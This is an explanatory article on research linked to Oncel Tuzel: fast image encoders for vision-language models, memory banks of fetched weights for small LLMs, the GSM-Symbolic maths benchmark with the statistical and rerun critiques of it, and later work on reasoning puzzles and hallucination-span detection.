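The new data raised the S4 model's ImageNet accuracy by 2.5 points but lowered its average over the 38 tests. Faghri and colleagues say that the dataset is biased towards classification, especially ImageNet, and that the models are not always the best at retrieval. They also warn that biases in the teacher models and the training data affect the models' output.

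### Why large images delay the first word

A vision-language model answers questions about images with text. Its image encoder turns the picture into visual tokens, which an LLM takes in together with the tokens of the question (words or pieces of words). The LLM has to process all these tokens before it can produce the first word of its answer, so the wait for that word is the time to encode the image plus the time to process the tokens.

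Reading charts and small print requires high-resolution images, which lengthen both parts of the wait. The widely used encoder ViT-L/14 cuts an image into squares of 14 × 14 pixels and outputs one token for each, so an image of 336 × 336 pixels produces 24 × 24 = 576 tokens. Doubling the image's width and height quadruples the number of tokens to 2,304, and the encoder's self-attention makes 16 times as many comparisons.

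In *FastVLM*, Vasu, Faghri and colleagues (2024) built an image encoder that shrinks its grid in stages. The first three stages, where the grid is large, use convolution, and the last two use self-attention. Each final token covers 64 × 64 pixels, so a 1024 × 1024 image gives 16 × 16 = 256 tokens, fewer than half as many as ViT-L/14 produces for a much smaller image.

The paper's largest speed-up is 85 times. FastVLM took 166 milliseconds to produce its first token, while LLaVA-OneVision, an earlier model with the same half-billion-weight LLM, took 14,124. Vasu and colleagues added separate timings for the encoder and the LLM, measured on a MacBook Pro with an M1 Max chip, not on a phone. LLaVA-OneVision ran at its highest resolution, 1152 × 1152, at which it encodes an image as 7,290 tokens. A controlled test that changed only the encoder gives a better estimate of the new encoder's contribution.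 In that test, the speed-up was 3.2 times over the larger SigLIP-SO400M encoder, at similar accuracy.

The accuracy comparison with LLaVA-OneVision is also slightly uneven. FastVLM scored 70.4% on DocVQA, a test of reading documents, and LLaVA-OneVision scored 70.0%, but FastVLM was trained on 12.5 million examples of questions and instructions about images, compared with 3.2 million for LLaVA-OneVision. A version of FastVLM trained on 1.1 million examples scored 61.0%.

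In an outside test, *VISion On Request* (2026) put the FastVLM encoder into LLaVA-OneVision, where it produced 36 tokens for each 384 × 384 piece of an image instead of 729. The model's results were comparable on easy benchmarks but fell further behind on hard ones, mainly where questions depended on fine detail. Because this setup splits large images into pieces, while FastVLM usually processes them whole, the test is better evidence of the risk of using few tokens than of FastVLM's own performance.

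### Fetching rare facts from a memory bank

An LLM stores facts in its weights, and a phone has to keep all of those weights in fast memory even though any one question needs few of the facts. For example, an assistant that sets reminders rarely needs to know Einstein's date of birth. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, with Tuzel as last author, combined a small LLM with a large bank of extra weights. The system fetches only the extra weights relevant to the question.

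They sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 groups, divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and continued to a fourth level. Each group can have its own block of weights. For each question, a text encoder finds the closest group at each level, and the program adds those groups' blocks to the LLM's feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located much of a model's factual knowledge. The main experiments used three levels. The smallest model uses 18 million of the 4.6 billion stored weights at a time, or one in 256.

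In ordinary training, every document changes every weight, so later documents can overwrite a rare fact. A block at the third level changes only when a document belongs to that block's group, which is one of 4,096, and the documents in each group are about similar things.

The table gives average scores, in per cent, on seven benchmarks that depend on specific knowledge. The generic block is a control that is as large as the fetched memory but the same for every question.

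| LLM weights | Fetched weights | Memory bank | No memory | Generic block | Fetched memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 18 million | 4.6 billion | 34.1 | 35.7 | 40.3 |
| 410 million | 50 million | 12.7 billion | 40.9 | 41.8 | 45.9 |
| 1.4 billion | 153 million | 21.1 billion | 49.7 | 51.3 | 54.9 |

With its memory, the smallest model nearly matches an ordinary model of 410 million weights. The models with memory trained for twice as long, but the extra training doesn't explain the gain, because doubling the ordinary model's training raised its score only to 41.1%.

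Fetching the right block instead of the generic one added between 3.6 and 4.6 points on these benchmarks but less than 1 point on benchmarks of common knowledge, which is good evidence that the bank mostly holds the rarer facts. In a test on the atomic numbers of the elements, the 1.4-billion-weight model's score rose from 17% to 83% on the elements that appear least often in the training data. Blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the bank lowered the 410-million-weight model's score on all the elements from 70% to 20%.

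In a separate comparison, the method also did better than looking up text. Relevant Wikipedia passages raised the largest model's score from 46.9% to 49.2%, while fetched memory raised it to 52.4% with less computation. However, Pouransari and colleagues used a simple form of text lookup and note that more sophisticated ones are possible. Combining both methods worked best for the 410-million-weight model.

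The bank still has to be stored, and it takes up 9 GB for the smallest model and 42 GB for the largest, which is a lot for a phone. Training the smallest model with its bank takes up to 1.7 times as much computation as training the model alone. Fetching from the bank added about 5% to the time for a 40-token answer, but the researchers measured this on a data-centre graphics card, and their estimates for slower storage assume hypothetical hardware. They left improving the small model's reasoning to future work. None of their benchmarks tests mathematics, the subject of GSM-Symbolic, an earlier paper that Tuzel co-wrote.

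## GSM-Symbolic: testing whether language models reason about mathematics

In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues published GSM8K, a benchmark of 8,792 grade-school mathematics questions, 1,319 of them for testing. The questions need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By 2024 the best LLMs answered about 95% of the test questions correctly, but the questions and answers had been public for three years. A model whose training data included them could score well by reproducing the answers. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues checked for this by rewriting the questions.

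Tuzel is the fourth of the paper's six authors and worked on it in the same years as the compact models for phones. Iman Mirzadeh and Mehrdad Farajtabar are the paper's contacts. All six authors share its conclusions, so these are not evidence of Tuzel's personal views on AI.

### Turning questions into templates

In one GSM8K question, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, bringing the total to 62 toys. The tube holds 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls.

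The template for this question keeps the wording but replaces Sophie, the nephew and the numbers with variables. Each number has a range, and the parts have to add up to the total. One possible version is solved with the same steps as the original but has 40 blocks, 25 animals and 60 rings out of a total of 245 toys, which leaves 120 balls.

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote templates for 100 questions and generated 50 versions of each, making 50 tests of 100 questions. They checked ten versions of every template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models got right. They then tested 21 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and four models from OpenAI. Every prompt began with eight examples solved step by step.

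New names and numbers made almost no difference to GPT-4o, which scored 95% on the 100 original questions and 94.9% on the new ones. Microsoft's much smaller Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1%, and its best and worst results on the 50 tests were about 15 points apart. It scored 89.1% when only the names changed and 84.9% when only the numbers changed.

### Added steps and irrelevant clauses

Other versions made the questions longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs 6 + 25 = $31. A harder version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which makes the total 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24. The hardest also takes 25% off any bill above $10, so the answer is $18.

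The last set of questions has no extra steps. Each contains a clause that sounds relevant but changes nothing, which Mirzadeh and colleagues call a "no-op", a programmer's word for an instruction that does nothing. Their main example is about kiwis. Oliver picks 44 on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. A small kiwi is still a kiwi, so the answer is

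44 + 58 + 88 = 190

OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One added step | Two added steps | No-op clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
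| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The paper's summary gives the largest no-op drop as "up to 65%", measured in percentage points. Phi-3-mini fell from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test to 18.0%, losing almost four fifths of its score.

### The pattern-matching hypothesis

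Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, rather than repeating steps seen before. They hypothesise that the LLMs of the time could not do this and would instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". In ordinary school problems nearly every number matters, and a phrase like "but five of them" often signals a subtraction. A model that has learned this association would subtract the small kiwis regardless of what the sentence means.

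This fits the no-op results well but the results for added steps less well, at least for the strongest model, o1-preview. It scored 92.7% on the rewritten questions and 94.0% with two more steps, so it could carry a method through longer problems. Its 15-point drop when the questions included an irrelevant clause was therefore not due to a general inability to combine steps.

### Did the scores really fall?

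Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) reanalysed the published results and argued that much of the reported decline could be due to chance. A score from only 100 questions is imprecise. Phi-3.5-mini's 88 correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy between about 80% and 93%, a range that includes its 82.1% on the new questions. By this standard, 21 of the 25 models showed no significant change, three did worse on the new questions, and one did better. Taken together, the models gave weak evidence of a drop.

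They also thought that the spread of scores across the 50 tests was nothing unusual. If a model answers each of 100 questions correctly with probability p, its score varies from test to test with a standard deviation of

√(100 · p · (1 − p))

The spread given by this formula is largest when p is one half. For Phi-3.5-mini, the formula gives 3.8 points on the rewritten questions and 5.0 with two added steps, so some increase is expected as questions get harder. The measured spread increased more, from 3.4 to 6.3 points, so the formula explains only part of the change.

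Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a different test, which treats the original score as exact and checks only whether the average of the 50 new scores differs from it. An average of 50 scores is precise, so even small differences are statistically significant. In a later version of the paper, they accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions because they disagree with Ivanova about what a reasoner is.

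Their example is a pupil who can do grade-school questions but not high-school ones, and so scores 50% every time on a test with ten of each. Treating each answer as a coin toss would wrongly predict that the score varies by a couple of questions. Similarly, they argue, a model that understands a question should get it right whatever the names are, and otherwise should keep getting it wrong. Gemma 2 9B instead gets the same question right with some names and wrong with others.

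That is a reasonable point about consistency, but it doesn't show that the average score fell. Inconsistency is also weak evidence of pattern matching, because someone who reasons well can still miscopy a number. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that people make such slips but think they are very rare on questions this easy.

### Larger numbers

Ivanova and colleagues suggested another explanation for the drop, which is that the new questions may require harder arithmetic. The template for the Sophie question uses totals from 100 to 500 and answers from 85 to 200. The original question had a total of 62 and an answer of 14, so the template cannot produce it.

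They measured how reliably two models add numbers of various lengths and used the results to estimate the effect on this one template. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance of getting all three calculations right was 82.1% with the published ranges and 86.6% with smaller, more realistic ones. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's whole drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points.

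An appendix to the ICLR version of *GSM-Symbolic* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 9B was almost always right on sums with answers of up to four digits. In its written solutions, 98.9% of calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the rewritten questions. If each question took four calculations, those rates would leave 95.7% and 93.4% of questions free of arithmetic errors, a difference of about 2 points. The paper reports a drop of 7.9 points for this model, so arithmetic probably explains only part of it.

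Arithmetic errors explain even less of the fall in accuracy on longer questions. With two added steps, Gemma got 97.1% of its calculations right. At that rate, about 75% of questions would have no arithmetic error even if each took ten calculations, but the model answered 41.8% correctly.

### Copied scores and a rerun

Some of the figures in this dispute are probably wrong. The paper's full results table covers seven models in both a base and an instruction-tuned version. In five of the seven pairs, the two versions have identical scores and standard deviations on the rewritten questions. Instruction tuning normally changes a model's scores, and in two of these five pairs the scores on the original questions differ a lot.

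Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and got different scores for each version. The table compares the two affected pairs (scores in per cent).

| Model | Original questions, 2024 paper | New questions, 2024 paper | Original questions, rerun | New questions, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, base | 50.0 | 25.6 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
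| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 33.0 | 25.6 | 31.0 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 61.0 | 74.6 | 55.0 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 74.0 | 74.6 | 77.0 | 69.9 |

Someone appears to have copied the tuned models' scores into the rows for the base models. This also affects the criticism by Ivanova and colleagues, because two of their four significant results probably come from the copied figures. They found three models significantly worse on the new questions, including base Gemma 7B, and only one significantly better, base Llama 3 8B.

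Długosz and colleagues also used a better statistical method. A question and its 50 rewritten versions tend to be similarly difficult, so their method gives each template its own difficulty and then estimates how much the rewriting changes a language model's chance of answering correctly. Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the rewritten questions. After a correction for running 20 tests at once, only Microsoft's Phi-2 still did significantly worse, falling from 60.0% to 39.7%.

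That correction makes it harder to conclude that any particular model did worse, but a small general drop is still the most likely explanation for the results. In the rerun, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new questions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. The 19 lower scores aren't independent evidence, because many of the models are closely related and all of them answered the same 100 original questions.

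Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the new questions contain larger numbers. When they accounted for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They also had the models write a short Python program for each question, so that the computer did the calculation. Phi-2 then scored slightly higher on the new questions (66.6%) than on the original ones (63.0%), which suggests that its difficulty was mostly with arithmetic.

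Number size did not explain the drops for Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a mathematics model from the French company Mistral. Those drops became insignificant once Długosz and colleagues reworded the prompt. The only explanation they found for these two models was the one Mirzadeh's group had proposed, that the models repeat patterns from their training data. They admit that extreme sensitivity to the prompt's format could produce the same result. They did not test newer models, OpenAI's models or the no-op questions.

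### Are the no-op clauses really irrelevant?

The statistical criticism doesn't apply to the no-op results. Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse on these questions, and considered this the most interesting part of the paper.

They also pointed to a result that does not fit the hypothesis well. Mirzadeh and colleagues had put eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, without the irrelevant clause, so a model only had to copy the method. Phi-3-medium barely improved, from 29.4% to 30.2%, while two weaker models improved much more. Gemma 2B went from 4.7% to 48.3%, and Mistral 7B from 16.2% to 62.5%. The stronger model mostly failed to match the pattern in the prompt, even though doing so would have given the right answer.

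Perhaps the stronger models assumed that the extra clause mattered, since people rarely mention details that have no bearing on their question. This assumption is more reasonable in some of the published examples than in others. In one, a customer buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of the items. The intended answer is $60. o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39, which is wrong but understandable, because the "if" suggests that the donation affects the answer.

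In a much clearer example, Liam has to work out what he should pay now for school supplies. The question gives today's prices and mentions that they were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which no sensible reading of the question supports.

In 2026, independent researchers tested the ambiguity explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its no-op questions, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses for 1,000 of the rewritten questions, 945 of which were usable. With these clauses, accuracy dropped about as much as in 2024. The researchers then kept only the clauses that GPT-5.5 judged truly irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

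For example, GPT-5.5 kept a clause about a discount on orders of 50 or more, where the customer is buying fewer. It removed a clause in which the referees later counted three of a player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. That change would affect the player's points total, so a solver would be right to use it.

GPT-4o is the most informative case because the original study included the same version. Its drop disappeared too, so newer and better models can't be the whole explanation.

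But the rerun has serious limits. Only 117 of the 945 questions passed the filter, too few to rule out a drop of several points. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses and kept 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%. The two often disagreed about individual clauses, although the drop disappeared with either model's selection. A language model wrote the clauses, so they may differ from Apple's. The filter may also have favoured easy questions, because if one LLM recognises a clause as irrelevant, other LLMs probably can too.

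So the rerun makes it likely that ambiguity caused much of GPT-4o's drop, but it can't show how many of Apple's own questions were ambiguous. The school supplies example shows that at least some of the 2024 errors were real. The newer models' results don't support the claim that they match patterns instead of reasoning, but questions this easy can't show how far their mathematical ability extends.

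### Later work on reasoning and reliability

Tuzel is not an author of Apple's next paper on this subject, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), but four of its six authors had also worked on GSM-Symbolic. The researchers gave puzzles to models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten, so the researchers could raise the difficulty by adding disks without changing the rules. The reasoning models did better than ordinary LLMs on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size.

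Tuzel's later work on reliability includes an ICLR 2026 paper on detecting hallucinated spans, the parts of an LLM's answer that are made up or unsupported. Identifying these spans is more useful than judging the whole answer because it shows readers which words to distrust. The paper appears to be the one that introduced RL4HS, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model by rewarding it for good outputs.

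According to *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), the reward is the F1 score, which measures how well the spans that the model marks overlap with the spans that people marked. Suppose the model marks 10 words, people marked 8, and 6 words are in both. The F1 score is then

2 × 6 / (10 + 8) ≈ 0.67

Marking the whole answer would catch every hallucinated word but lower the score, because it would increase the denominator. *SOPO* (2026), which proposes a rival method, says RL4HS was the first to use reinforcement learning for this task and outperformed proprietary models. But it notes that the F1 reward made training unbalanced and that RL4HS needed an extra correction for this. Its main objection is that a single number doesn't show whether the model misplaced the boundaries, missed part of a false statement, or marked something true.
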